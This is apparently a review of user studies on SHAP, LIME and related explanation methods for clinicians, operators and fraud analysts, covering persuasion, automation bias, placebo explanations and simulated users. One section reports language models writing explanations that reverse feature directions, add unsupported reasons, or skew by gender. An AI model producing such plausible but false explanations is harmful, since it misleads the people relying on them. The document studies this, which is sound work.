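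*Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control* (2025) computed SHAP values at every step as an AI system controlled industrial compressed air, then plotted them beside the changes in demand and pressure. An engineer can study the plot at their own pace to check that the system responds sensibly, but an operator would have to follow the scores as they changed while watching other displays.

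### Choosing an action

An operator also has to decide what to do, and a feature attribution does not include a recommended action. An anaesthetist can change the ventilator's settings but not the patient's BMI. In Prescience, drugs and settings under the anaesthetist's control accounted for only about 20% of the risk prediction.

Even a score for something the anaesthetist controls can point to the wrong action. Prescience's model associated low inhaled oxygen with a higher risk of hypoxaemia, as expected, but it also associated high inhaled oxygen with a higher risk. Lundberg and colleagues suggested that this could reflect differences between patients that the model had not captured. For example, anaesthetists may give more oxygen to patients already in danger. A purple bar labelled "high oxygen" could then be faithful to the model, but an anaesthetist who responded by reducing the oxygen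 might harm the patient.

*Human-Centricity in Industry 5.0* (2026), a survey of research on factory work, concludes that SHAP and LIME scores also rarely help factory-floor operators act, although they make sense to data scientists. It describes a system for monitoring workers' fatigue, in which SHAP identified chest movement and maximum heart rate as the main predictors. The dashboard showed the worker's physical signs and a fatigue score but did not turn them into instructions, such as a change to the work schedule.

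*Explaining Process Control Optimisation Recommendations via GradientSHAP and Implicit Differentiation* (2026) reports that process-control experts reviewing its explanations skipped the detailed attributions and looked for the recommended action. The researchers moved the recommendation to the first sentence, removed the raw SHAP values and rounded the numbers, so that a pressure of 166.8 bar became 165 bar. The experts' comments justified redesigning the text, but they don't show that the new version leads to better decisions.

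Putting the recommendation first may also encourage automation bias, since an operator can follow it without reading the reasons. A test therefore has to include some bad advice. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) gave 35 clinicians 12 descriptions of medical emergencies. They had no AI support in three cases, AI-organised information in three, and both information and a recommendation, sometimes deliberately wrong, in six. Researchers could use the same design to compare a recommendation alone with a recommendation and its reasons.

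Explanations may be easier to use if they refer to things operators already work with. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (2026), which concerns a simulation of UK airspace, proposes showing an AI system's plans in the format of the paper strips controllers use to record flights. It also suggests showing the smallest change in conditions that would have led to a different decision, but advises against showing a controller every branch of the system's reasoning in real time.

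In *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026), controllers watched AI agents direct simulated traffic, on a display that marked the aircraft each agent treated as relevant. They noticed that one agent treated a faster aircraft catching up with a slower one as a risk, although it was only 12 knots faster. The display helped them recognise that the agent was too cautious. But they were checking the agent's decisions, much as an engineer would, and did not have to direct the traffic themselves.

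## Clinicians shown a SHAP plot with and without a written explanation

A doctor who sees a SHAP plot still has to work out what its bars mean for the patient. *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025), in *npj Digital Medicine*, tested the effect of adding a written clinical explanation to help doctors interpret the plot. The plots explained recommendations from software that advises doctors on blood for surgery.

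### Advice on blood for surgery

The participants were 63 surgeons and physicians who had prescribed blood products before operations. For each written case, they made a decision, saw the software's advice, and decided again. The advice came in three forms: the result only, the result with a SHAP plot, and the result with a SHAP plot and a written clinical explanation. Each form was used for six cases, and the researchers balanced the order so that practice or fatigue would not favour one form.

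They measured acceptance by weight of advice, the share of the distance from a person's first estimate to the advice that the person moves:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{first estimate}}{\text{advice} - \text{first estimate}}$$

A doctor who first says 2 units of blood, is advised 6 and settles on 4 has a weight of 0.5. The weight is 0 if the doctor ignores the advice and 1 if the doctor adopts it. The measure can make a small change look large, because a doctor who moves from 5 units to the advised 6 also gets a weight of 1.

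Participants also completed questionnaires on trust, satisfaction with the explanation, and usability. These are the averages:

| Measure | Result only | With SHAP plot | With SHAP plot and text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of advice | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Trust | 25.7 | 28.9 | 31.0 |
| Satisfaction | 18.6 | 27.0 | 31.9 |
| Usability (0 to 100) | 60.3 | 68.5 | 72.7 |

Clinicians followed the advice more when the SHAP plot came with a written explanation than with either of the other forms. They also rated this form highest, although the low satisfaction score for "result only" is to be expected because that form included no explanation.

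The effect on decisions varied by department. Emergency doctors' average weight of advice rose from 0.43 with the result only to 0.69 with the SHAP plot and 0.83 when a written explanation was added. In surgical departments, the figures were 0.48, 0.50 and 0.58, and the differences were not statistically significant (p = 0.67). Yet the surgical group's trust score rose about as much as everyone else's, from 25.1 to 30.9. These groups were small, but the surgeons' results show that people can report more trust in a system without clearly following its advice more.

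Like the test of Prescience, the study lacks a useful comparison. No group received the written explanation without the SHAP plot, so the study can't show whether the plot contributed anything once clinicians had the text.

### Following advice and making the right decision

Following advice more is an improvement only if the advice is right. Suppose the doctor who first said 2 units and was advised 6 moved by the study's average weights. The final order would be 4.0 units with the result only, 4.4 with the SHAP plot and 4.9 with the text. If the patient needs 6 units, the order is about one unit short with the text, compared with two with the result only. If the patient needs only 2, the order is about three units over with the text, compared with two. The weight of advice with the text is 0.73 in both cases, so it doesn't measure whether the text improved the order.

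None of the study's four measures records whether the final decision was right or whether clinicians resisted wrong advice. The results therefore show that the text made the software more persuasive and popular, but not that it improved decisions. If the software is usually more accurate than the doctors, more persuasion should help on average, but then a plain statement of the software's accuracy might work as well as an explanation. Unlike such a statement, an explanation is meant to help a doctor judge which advice to follow.

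Explanations do not always increase acceptance. In *The influence of explainable vs non-explainable clinical decision support systems* (2023), Laxar, Eitenberger and colleagues asked 32 physicians to estimate the survival chances of 59 critically ill patients before and after advice from one of two AI systems. Only one system explained its advice, but the weight of advice, which measures how far physicians moved their estimates toward the advice, did not differ significantly between the two (p = 0.115).

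### Optometrists who received wrong advice

An experiment that used SHAP and deliberately included errors comes closer to testing that promise. In *Explainable AI Enhances Glaucoma Referrals, Yet the Human-AI Team Still Falls Short*, Gomez, Breininger and colleagues (2024) asked 87 optometrists how soon patients with glaucoma, a disease that damages the optic nerve, should see a specialist. The choices were within 3 months, in 3 to 12 months, or not at present. The researchers counted an answer as correct if it matched whether and when the patient had surgery.

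Each optometrist judged five cases without AI and five with each of three kinds of support. One gave only a recommendation, and another added the names of the three features with the largest SHAP values, such as a thin layer of nerve fibres in the retina, but not the values themselves. The last used a different model, a scorecard that adds up points for each risk factor. In each set with support, one of the five recommendations was wrong.

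| | No AI | Recommendation only | With SHAP features | With scorecard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct referrals | 51% | 58% | 60% | 62% |
| Agreement with all recommendations | – | 72% | 78% | 79% |
| Agreement with wrong recommendations | – | 77% | 92% | 85% |

All three kinds of support improved accuracy, with no significant differences among them. Always following the AI would have given 80% accuracy. The SHAP features significantly increased agreement with wrong recommendations, by 15 percentage points (p = 0.02), while the averages imply that agreement with correct recommendations rose by only about four points. The features therefore seem to have influenced the optometrists most when the AI was wrong.

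Gomez and colleagues advise caution about this result because each optometrist saw only one wrong recommendation of each kind. The result is still a reason to be careful about relying on questionnaires, since the optometrists' trust ratings were almost the same for the three kinds of support (p = 0.90) and did not reflect the extra agreement with wrong advice.

### Text and heatmaps for chest X-rays

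*Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) tested written explanations and Grad-CAM heatmaps rather than SHAP plots. In the study, 85 doctors and medical students each judged 80 chest X-rays in four sets of 20. They saw the AI's suggested finding alone, with a heatmap, with a written explanation, or with both. The suggestion was wrong 30% of the time. A model trained on radiologists' reports wrote the explanations from the X-ray itself, so they did not describe the heatmap.

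Participants liked the text best and the heatmaps least. They thought the system with heatmaps was less accurate than the one with text, although both gave equally accurate advice. But when the advice was wrong, participants judged the X-ray correctly 6.2 percentage points less often with text alone than with a heatmap alone, and 7.3 points less often than with both. Across all cases, participants' accuracy did not differ significantly between the four conditions.

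Three radiologists rated how much correct information each explanation contained. Wrong advice was especially persuasive when the text explaining it was relatively accurate. An explanation can describe a real shadow on the lung and still support the wrong diagnosis, so checking its facts is not enough to check the advice.

The better results with text and a heatmap together give some support for combining text with a SHAP plot, as the blood study did. However, a doctor can check a heatmap by looking at the marked part of the X-ray to see whether the finding is there. With a SHAP bar for a blood test, the doctor can confirm the test result but not how much it should count.

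*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found a milder effect of written explanations. Participants overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without them and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The explanations' effect on how often participants followed advice did not differ significantly between right and wrong advice, so the study found no evidence that they helped participants tell the two apart.

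### Language models that narrate SHAP and LIME

Clinicians have good reasons to want some text alongside a SHAP plot. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, an interview study with cardiovascular staff, most participants found SHAP plots intuitive after a short introduction, but one clinician said, "I don't know what a SHAP value is," and another wanted the plot to include normal ranges. Another advantage of text is that screen readers can read it aloud. Peixoto, Pandey and colleagues (2025), in *Who Benefits from AI Explanations?*, reviewed 79 user studies of AI explanations, most often SHAP and LIME, and found only one that included people with any visual impairment.

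Experts can't write a new explanation for every prediction, so researchers have turned to language models. Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, describe a typical procedure for decisions about loans, jobs and education. A program computes the SHAP values and selects the three largest. It then gives a language model:

- a description of the data and the decision
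- an explanation of what SHAP values mean
- the person's details, with averages for people who received a favourable decision
- the three selected features and their SHAP values
- instructions on content, length and style.

In one example, a loan applicant reads that the main reason for the refusal was the length of the loan. The applicant had asked for 48 months, while approved applicants averaged about 18. This comparison makes the explanation easier to understand, but it comes from the added averages, not from the SHAP value.

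The instructions can also specify a reader. *ProfileXAI* (Corrales, Ferro Sánchez and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that chooses between SHAP, LIME and Anchor (a method that explains a prediction with a short rule) for each case and retrieves relevant passages from medical articles. A language model then writes one of three versions of the explanation. Engineers get the raw scores and performance figures, experts in the field get their own terminology, and non-technical readers get plain language with examples. Average satisfaction scores for the three explanation methods ranged from 3.7 to 4.1 out of 5, but a language model simulated the readers and their ratings, so the scores do not show that real doctors would be satisfied.

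### What readers gain from the text

Studies with real readers have mostly measured opinions. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) showed 128 people plots from five explanation methods, including SHAP and LIME, with and without text that GPT-5.6 Sol wrote from an image of the plot. The text raised perceived understanding by 0.35 points and perceived trust by 0.26 on five-point scales. People with the least experience of such plots gained most. The researchers did not test whether participants understood the plots correctly, and many people in Kaur's study were confident while misreading them.

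In *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection*, 12 cardiologists read heartbeat reports that a language model wrote from SHAP values. Eleven agreed that the reports increased their trust in the model. The survey did not measure whether the reports would improve their diagnoses.

Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, measured performance using language models in place of human readers. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 judged forecasts of a household's electricity use. When estimating the size of a forecast's error, they chose the right range 41.7% of the time with SHAP values and the forecasting model's performance figures, and 39.2% when they also had a written explanation. Text did not improve accuracy on any of the five tasks, but it raised the judges' confidence. A comparison with uninformative text indicated that this was due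 to the presence of text rather than its content. When the inputs were unlike the training data, explanations made the judges less likely to notice that a forecast was unreliable. Human readers might behave differently, but the experiment's design would be useful for testing them.

### Reasons that SHAP does not supply

A SHAP value does not show why the model responds to a feature. A fluent explanation usually includes a reason, so the language model writing it adds one from its general knowledge.

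Suppose a patient's low haemoglobin has a SHAP value of +1.5 units of blood. The explanation "Low haemoglobin raised the recommendation by 1.5 units" restates that value, while "The patient needs more blood because low haemoglobin leaves less reserve for bleeding" adds a medical reason. That reason may be sound, but the SHAP value isn't evidence that the model learned it. A doctor could easily take the reason as the model's own and trust the advice more. *Who Are You Explaining To?* (2026) warns about both unsupported claims and confusing attribution with cause.

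Written explanations sometimes contradict the scores they describe. Van den Bulck and colleagues had five language models explain 400 unfavourable decisions and checked whether each explanation gave the correct direction for the three main features. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right 98.6% of the time and GPT-4.1 94.4%, but Ministral 14B was right 76.2% of the time and GPT-4o mini 71.2%. In 86% of the errors, the explanation gave a feature that had counted in the person's favour as a reason for the refusal. The researchers call such statements plausible falsehoods.

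In one dataset, having one to five years of experience always counted in an employee's favour. GPT-4o mini's text reversed this in 37 of 39 cases, on the grounds that longer experience goes with stability and commitment. More women than men had one to five years of experience, so the text gave the right direction for the most important feature to only 37% of women and 70% of men. Hiding people's gender from the language model would not solve this, because the number of years triggered the error. In another dataset, text from two of the models falsely attributed past difficulties to students who had never failed a class.

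The stronger models made few such errors, but the 98.6% score for direction does not measure whether the added reasons are correct. An explanation could state haemoglobin's direction, value and rank correctly and still claim, without evidence, that the model being explained used medical reasoning.

The problem is greater when the text has little connection to the attribution. *Standalone LLM and a Pre-specified Agentic Pipeline for Explaining ICU Mortality Predictions* (2026) compared a language model's explanations of 14 intensive-care predictions with the SHAP values. The text matched the direction of the predicted risk 92.9% of the time, but half of the explanations mentioned none of the main SHAP features. A clinician reading one of those would have seen believable reasons for the prediction, but not the features that had driven it.

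### Checking the text before anyone reads it

*Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) reports that a credit-risk system built in the recommended way failed even a minimal check of its written explanations, and supports adding a separate verification step. He and Martens built such a step in *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026). One language model writes the explanation. Another extracts each feature's stated rank, direction and value from the text, and a simple program compares them with the SHAP table. The first model then revises the text using a list of the errors.

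With Claude Sonnet 4.5 in both roles, the number of explanations with errors fell from 30 out of 100 to 3. The same checker produced the final count, so any errors it could not detect would remain uncounted. It also accepted vague amounts such as "many" as correct. When the researchers added another agent to make the text flow better, the accuracy of the feature rankings fell on four of the five datasets.

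*EviGen* (2026) describes a stricter format for explanations of predictions from medical records. For each factor, the language model must give a short summary, an exact quotation from the record, its reasoning and the attribution score. A program flags any quotation it can't find in the record. This lets a clinician check the evidence without reading the whole record. But a matching quotation doesn't prove that the reasoning beside it is medically sound, or that the prediction model used that reasoning.

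## Fraud analysts: two experiments with different answers

The test of Prescience had no group that saw the model's score without an explanation. Two experiments on fraud detection at an online retailer included this comparison. In both, the same three professional analysts reviewed real payments that the retailer's own model had scored. Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021), in *How can I choose an explainer?*, found that the analysts were most accurate when they saw neither the score nor an explanation. Amarasinghe and colleagues (first posted in 2022, published in 2024) found that the score made the analysts faster and more accurate. Adding explanations to the score did not improve their decisions and tended to slow them down.

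### What the analysts had to decide

The retailer's model, a random forest, gives each payment a risk score from 0 to 1,000. The system automatically approves payments that score below 500 (82.1% of the total) and declines those above 617 (3.2%). The analysts review the payments in between, along with some that separate rules flag, so they mostly see payments that the model can't clearly classify as fraudulent or legitimate.

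For each payment, an analyst can check the addresses, the items, the customer's device and the history of the card or account. LIME and SHAP scores come from the same data and model, so they contain no extra evidence of fraud. Jessica Hullman, in *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, points out that an ideal decision-maker who already had the data would gain nothing from such scores. Real analysts are not ideal, and a payment has more than a hundred features, so an explanation could help them by showing which few to check.

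### The 2021 experiment

Jesus and colleagues asked the analysts to approve or decline payments in three stages. The analysts reviewed 200 payments with only the data, then 200 with the data and the score, and then, for each of three explanation methods, 300 with the data, the score and an explanation. The researchers chose the payments so that half were fraudulent.

Every explanation listed the six features with the largest scores, described in plain language. Red marked features that raised the risk and green marked those that lowered it. All three methods used this format, so presentation could not account for any difference in results.

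The three methods were LIME, TreeSHAP and TreeInterpreter, a program by Ando Saabas that explains models built from decision trees. Each split in a tree has an average outcome for the training examples that reach it. TreeInterpreter follows one input down the tree and credits each change in this average to the feature just tested. *From unbiased MDI Feature Importance to Explainable AI for Trees* (Loecher, 2020) reproduces Saabas's example of a tree that predicts house prices in thousands of dollars. The average price is 22.60. The number of rooms lowers the prediction by 2.64, the share of poorer residents by 5.04 and air pollution by 1.96, which gives about 12.95. For a forest, the program averages the scores over all the trees.

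TreeInterpreter uses the heuristic that, in the fever and cough example, lowered cough's score when the model depended on cough more. Lundberg and colleagues traced this fault to the heuristic's use of only the order in which the tree tests features, whereas SHAP averages over all orders.

These were the results:

| Information shown | Accuracy | Frauds caught | Genuine payments declined | Time per payment |
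|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 62.0% | 35.9% | 15.7% | 59.5 s |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 25.0% | 19.6% | 44.6 s |
| With LIME | 58.6% | 27.0% | 10.1% | 50.3 s |
| With SHAP | 59.7% | 31.1% | 12.0% | 45.7 s |
| With TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 25.6% | 12.7% | 43.0 s |

Jesus and colleagues counted a difference as significant if p was below 0.1, looser than the usual 0.05. By this standard, the score made analysts faster (p < 0.01) but less accurate (p = 0.08). With the score alone, their accuracy was barely above the 50% expected from guessing. They were also significantly faster with each kind of explanation than with the data only.

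Accuracy was six to nine points higher with explanations than with the score alone, but the difference was not statistically significant. The explanations may have undone much of the harm from the score, or the gain may have been due to chance. The researchers had planned the sample to detect differences of about 15 points, so the experiment could easily have missed a real gain of nine.

### How varied the explanations were

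LIME's explanations were much more repetitive than the others. Across all the payments, they used 34 of the 111 available features, while SHAP's used 89 and TreeInterpreter's used 107. One feature appeared in 89.7% of LIME's explanations, compared with 45.3% for TreeInterpreter's most common feature.

An analyst who sees the same feature in nine explanations out of ten learns little about what is unusual in the current payment. This may be why the analysts rated LIME significantly lower than the other two methods for helping them decide faster. However, variety alone does not make an explanation useful, since picking features at random would also produce varied explanations.

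The methods' explanations of the same payment also differed. On average, SHAP and TreeInterpreter shared 53.0% of their six features, LIME and SHAP 41.0%, and LIME and TreeInterpreter 23.5%. Even so, the analysts' accuracy did not differ significantly between the three methods.

### A more realistic version

Amarasinghe and colleagues thought the 2021 experiment differed too much from the analysts' normal work. They kept the retailer, the model, the analysts and the three explanation methods, but used new payments and changed much of the design.

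| | 2021 experiment | 2022 experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent payments | 50% | 15%, the real rate |
| Payments per condition | 200 or 300 | 500 |
| Analysts' choices | Approve or decline | Approve, decline or escalate to a senior analyst |
| Main measure of correctness | Accuracy | Percent dollar regret |
| Sham explanations | None | Random features and irrelevant features |
| Questions about confidence | None | After decisions in every condition |

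### Percent dollar regret

Accuracy counts every mistake equally, but approving a fraudulent payment usually costs the retailer more than declining a genuine one of the same value. Mistakes on large payments also matter more. Amarasinghe and colleagues therefore measured how much revenue the analysts' mistakes cost, as a share of what perfect decisions would have earned. With their estimates of the costs, the formula is

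$$\text{percent dollar regret} = 100 \times \frac{3F + 0.8D}{4G}$$

where $F$ is the value of the fraudulent payments approved, $D$ is the value of the genuine payments declined, and $G$ is the value of all the genuine payments.

The 4 is the sale plus the customer's expected future purchases, which the researchers put at three times the sale. A customer whose payment fails may pay another way, so the researchers assumed a 50% chance of losing the sale and a 10% chance of losing the future purchases. This gives 0.5 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.8. An approved fraud costs three times its value because the retailer loses the item, refunds the card's owner and pays a surcharge. It may also attract more fraud and lead to penalties from card processors.

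Suppose two analysts each review the same 20 payments of \$100, of which three are fraudulent. Perfect decisions would earn 17 × \$400 = \$6,800.

| | Frauds approved | Genuine payments declined | Accuracy | Cost of mistakes | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst 1 | 1 | 2 | 85% | \$300 + \$160 = \$460 | 6.8% |
| Analyst 2 | 2 | 0 | 90% | \$600 | 8.8% |

Analyst 2 is more accurate but costs the retailer more.

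The researchers assumed that senior analysts always decide correctly, so escalating a payment adds 600 seconds to the decision time but nothing to the regret. They based the cost figures on data analysis and conversations with the analysts, and reported that their findings were stable when they tried other values.

### Results of the 2022 experiment

| Information shown | Regret | Time per payment | Accuracy | Frauds caught | Escalated |
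|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 9.5% | 79.2 s | 76.6% | 48.6% | 5.9% |
| Data and score | 8.9% | 51.3 s | 82.2% | 49.3% | 2.2% |
| With TreeSHAP | 9.7% | 67.3 s | 81.9% | 38.4% | 3.2% |
| With TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 65.6 s | 80.9% | 40.5% | 2.8% |
| With LIME | 11.6% | 57.7 s | 83.2% | 38.7% | 2.6% |
| With random features | 9.0% | 56.3 s | 82.7% | 38.7% | 1.2% |
| With irrelevant features | 9.7% | 62.2 s | 81.2% | 29.9% | 1.6% |

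The score cut the average time by 28 seconds (p = 0.0001). About 22 of those seconds came from fewer escalations, at 600 seconds each, so the analysts' own decisions became only slightly faster. Accuracy rose by almost six percentage points (p = 0.03), but regret hardly changed. The analysts declined fewer genuine payments but still missed about half of the frauds, and missing a fraud is the more expensive mistake.

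LIME had both the highest accuracy and the highest regret. Accuracy is a poor measure here because most payments are genuine. An analyst who approved everything would be correct about 85% of the time, more often than the real analysts in any condition, but would have a regret of about 13% if all payments had the same value.

None of the explanation methods differed significantly from the score alone in regret, accuracy or escalations. TreeSHAP slowed the analysts by 16 seconds (p = 0.01) and TreeInterpreter by 14 seconds (p = 0.03). LIME slowed them by six seconds, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

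The analysts' high regret with LIME may reflect the payments they reviewed in that condition. Martin, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations with Simulated User Studies*, calculated what the regret would have been if the fraud model had made every decision itself. It was 16.4% on the payments in the LIME condition and 10.9% on those in the TreeSHAP condition, so the analysts probably had a harder set with LIME. The 90% confidence intervals for the analysts' regret ran from 6.8% to 11.2% with the score alone and from 7.8% to 11.6% with TreeSHAP. The experiment therefore found no evidence that explanations helped, but it can't rule out a modest benefit or harm.

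The analysts felt surer of their decisions as they received more information. They said they were sure 12% of the time with only the data, 24% with the score, and more than ten percentage points above that with explanations (p < 0.001). Their decisions did not improve to match. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in a later study at Feedzai, the fraud-detection company whose researchers worked on both experiments.

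### Placebo explanations

An explanation might change what analysts do regardless of its content. For example, seeing any list of warnings might make them check a payment more carefully. Drug trials control for this kind of effect by giving some patients a placebo, and *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022) describes studies of technology that similarly use a sham version of a system.

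Amarasinghe and colleagues used two kinds of placebo. One listed features picked at random, and the other listed details with no bearing on fraud, such as the seconds in the payment's timestamp or the last two digits of the internet address. The analysts still had the real data and score.

Regret was about the same with the placebos as with the real explanations, so the experiment provided no evidence that the features chosen by LIME or SHAP led to better decisions than features chosen at random. The placebos also slowed the analysts by 11 seconds compared with the score alone (p = 0.08), so some of the delay from real explanations may come from reading any extra text.

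With placebo explanations, the analysts were about as sure of their decisions as with the score alone, and significantly less sure than with real explanations. The extra confidence therefore seems to have come from the content of the real explanations. But the analysts could probably tell that the placebos were poor, unlike patients who can't tell a sugar pill from a drug. They rated the available information lower when they had the data, the score and a placebo than when they had only the data.

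### Why the answers differed

Neither experiment found that explanations significantly improved accuracy once analysts had the model's score, so their results on explanations differ less than the published comparison suggests. Amarasinghe and colleagues wrote that the 2021 paper by Jesus and colleagues had attributed a statistically significant gain in accuracy to explanations, but Jesus and colleagues had reported that the gain over the score alone was not significant.

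The real conflict is over the score itself, which lowered accuracy by 11 points in 2021 and raised it by almost six in 2022. One possible reason is the fraud rate. If $p$ is the share of payments that are fraudulent, then

$$\text{accuracy} = p \times \text{share of frauds caught} + (1-p) \times \text{share of genuine payments approved}$$

In 2021 the analysts approved about three-quarters of the payments, although half were fraudulent. This would be a reasonable habit in their normal work, where fraud is much rarer, but it led to many mistakes in the experiment. The formula shows what their accuracy would have been at the real fraud rate if they had caught the same share of frauds and approved the same share of genuine payments:

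| Information shown in 2021 | Accuracy with 50% fraud | Accuracy with 15% fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Data only | 62.0% | 77.0% |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 72.1% |
| With LIME | 58.6% | 80.5% |
| With SHAP | 59.7% | 79.5% |

At the real fraud rate, the analysts would have done better with LIME or SHAP than with the data alone. The 2021 finding that data alone gave the most accurate decisions therefore depended on the artificial fraud rate. The calculation is rough, because analysts might decline fewer payments if they noticed that fraud was rarer.

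The fraud rate does not explain why the score lowered accuracy in 2021, because accuracy is still lower with the score in the right-hand column. Chance could account for much of the drop. The percentages correspond to 26 frauds caught and 18 genuine payments declined with the score, compared with 33 and 17 without it, so a slightly different set of payments could have reduced the gap considerably.

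The option to escalate may also have helped in 2022. In 2021, an analyst who disagreed with the score had to choose between it and their own judgement, but in 2022 they could pass the payment to someone else. The analysts had also practised the task in the earlier experiment. Amarasinghe and colleagues made all their changes at once, so their results can't show which ones mattered.

### Three analysts and a fixed order

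Both experiments had only three participants. Amarasinghe and colleagues used a statistical model to adjust for differences between analysts and in payment value, and the effects on decision time stayed almost the same, so it is less likely that one unusually slow person produced the result. The results do not show how analysts elsewhere would respond, but they are more informative about this retailer's team because the three were all the analysts available for its system.

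The order of the conditions is a more serious problem. In both experiments the analysts first saw only the data, then the score, and then the explanations. People usually get faster with practice, so practice may explain some of the time the score appeared to save.

Practice can't explain why analysts were slower with TreeSHAP than with the score alone, since they saw TreeSHAP later. But TreeSHAP was the first explanation they saw in 2022, so some of the delay may have come from getting used to a new display. The placebos came last, and Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that the analysts had by then learned to ignore unhelpful explanations. That could be why they were faster with random features than with TreeSHAP (p = 0.08). Mixing the conditions, or giving each analyst a different order, would have reduced these order effects.

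The analysts also pointed out that they normally get continual feedback on their decisions. They got none in the experiment, so they could not learn when to rely on an explanation. A longer trial might give a different result.

### What the analysts wanted

In interviews after the 2022 experiment, the analysts asked for more context, such as how the highlighted features had related to past decisions. An analyst who reads that a new device raised the risk might also want to know how often similar payments were fraudulent, which SHAP values don't show.

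They also suggested rearranging the screen based on the explanations, so that the most relevant details were easier to find. The experiments had added the explanations to an already full screen, which gave the analysts more to read. Using the scores to decide what to display could save time without asking anyone to interpret them.

### Screening explanations with simulated users

Professional analysts have little time for experiments, so researchers can test only a few designs on them. In *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022) proposed using simulated users to rule out unpromising explanations before testing the rest on people. A simulated user is a machine-learning model trained on the information a person would see and the right answers. Researchers then test the model on new cases. If it does no better with an explanation than without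 one, the explanation probably contains little that would help a person.

They compared simulated users with groups of 20 people recruited online, on tasks that included these two:

| Task | Information shown | Simulated users' accuracy | People's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say whether increasing a feature would raise the prediction | LIME | 99.7% | 69.4% |
| | SHAP | 64.9% | 41.4% |
| | No explanation | 60.3% | 48.6% |
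| Say whether missing ages had been replaced with the average | SHAP | 100% | 67.4% |
| | LIME | 75.9% | 48.0% |
| | Predictions only | 67.3% | 40.7% |

LIME was much better for the first task, as expected, because its scores are slopes. SHAP was better for finding the replaced ages, one of the faults in Kaur's exercise. People did much better at this with SHAP than with predictions alone. The simulated users identified the best explanation for each task, but they were far more accurate than people. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend using simulations to choose what to test, not to replace human studies.

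Other researchers ask a language model to play the user. *ConSim* (2025) did this with GPT-4o mini and Gemini models to compare explanations on a larger scale than human studies allow. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, found that small changes in wording could make language models' answers diverge from people's. They recommend checking the models against human responses for every new use.

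Martin and colleagues applied Chen's method to the fraud task. They trained each simulated user on 1,000 payments and tested it on the 500 that the analysts had reviewed in the matching condition. Regret was 7.1% with TreeInterpreter, 8.1% with TreeSHAP, 10.3% with LIME and 9.7% with no explanation. The confidence intervals overlapped, so no method was clearly better than the score alone, as in the human experiment. This match is weak support for simulated users, because any test with too few payments could also fail to find a difference. The simulated users were also no better than the fraud model's own score at predicting which payments an analyst would decline.

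The researchers then used the simulation to test a screen that showed only the score and the six features in the explanation. Regret hardly changed with TreeInterpreter (from 7.1% to 7.2%) and rose slightly with TreeSHAP (from 8.1% to 9.7%). With LIME it rose from 10.3% to 15.2%, probably because LIME so often listed the same features.

Martin and colleagues asked fraud analysts which features mattered for different kinds of payment. For fraudulent payments, the features in TreeInterpreter's and TreeSHAP's explanations matched the analysts' answers slightly better than LIME's did. A screen with six features instead of 112 could save analysts a lot of reading, but the study did not test one with them. The analysts considered all the features about equally important for genuine payments, so they might find it hard to approve a payment after seeing only six. The shorter screen could also hide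 evidence that was given too little weight in the model, which an analyst reviewing an uncertain payment might need to see.

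## Fraud analysts and eight versions of the Shapley value

In the two earlier fraud experiments, three analysts saw the conditions in a fixed order. In April 2026, Oliveira e Silva and colleagues at Feedzai and the University of Porto reported a larger experiment with a random order. They collected 3,735 case reviews from 37 participants, five of whom were professional fraud analysts. They wanted to know whether it matters to the reader how SHAP fills in an absent feature, so they compared eight ways of doing it with a control condition that had no explanation.

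### Eight ways to fill in an absent feature

The choice changes the scores for the fraud alert from the first section, a large payment from a new device with a foreign address. Suppose the retailer has ten past payments. Seven are small payments from a known device with a domestic address. One is like those seven but large. The last two come from a new device with a foreign address, and one is small and the other large.

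| Version | What replaces the absent features | New device | Foreign address | Large amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero baseline | Zeros | 0 | 0.425 | 0.075 |
| Mean baseline | Average values (here, those of an ordinary payment) | 0.267 | 0.267 | 0.067 |
| Uniform | Any possible values, all equally likely | 0.177 | 0.177 | 0.040 |
| Marginal | Values from one random past payment | 0.214 | 0.214 | 0.057 |
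| Joint-marginal | Each value from a separate random past payment | 0.241 | 0.241 | 0.057 |
| Conditional | Values from past payments that match the known features | 0.191 | 0.191 | 0.103 |
| Counterfactual | Values from an altered copy of this payment that the model considers safe | 0 | 0.450 | 0 |
| Filtered conditional | Values from past payments that the model considered safe | 0.268 | 0.268 | 0.058 |

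In this example, the feature is the number of days since the customer first used the device. The new device scores 0 with the zero baseline because that number is already zero.

The marginal and joint-marginal versions differ only when at least two features are absent. The marginal version takes all the absent values from the same past payment, so it keeps new devices and foreign addresses together. The joint-marginal version can combine a new device with a domestic address, although no past payment had both.

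The large amount gets its highest score from the conditional version. Half of the past payments for large amounts also had a new device and a foreign address, so a large amount makes the other two warning signs more likely. The conditional version credits a feature for what it reveals about other features, as with the duplicated blood test.

For the counterfactual version, a program searches for a small change that would make the payment look safe. Here it found that a domestic address would reduce the fraud probability from 0.70 to 0.25, so the address gets all the credit. A known device would have had the same effect, and would have got all the credit if the search had found it first.

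### Amortised SHAP

KernelSHAP is too slow for a system that has to explain each payment within milliseconds, and TreeSHAP does not work on logistic regression, one of the two types of model in the experiment.

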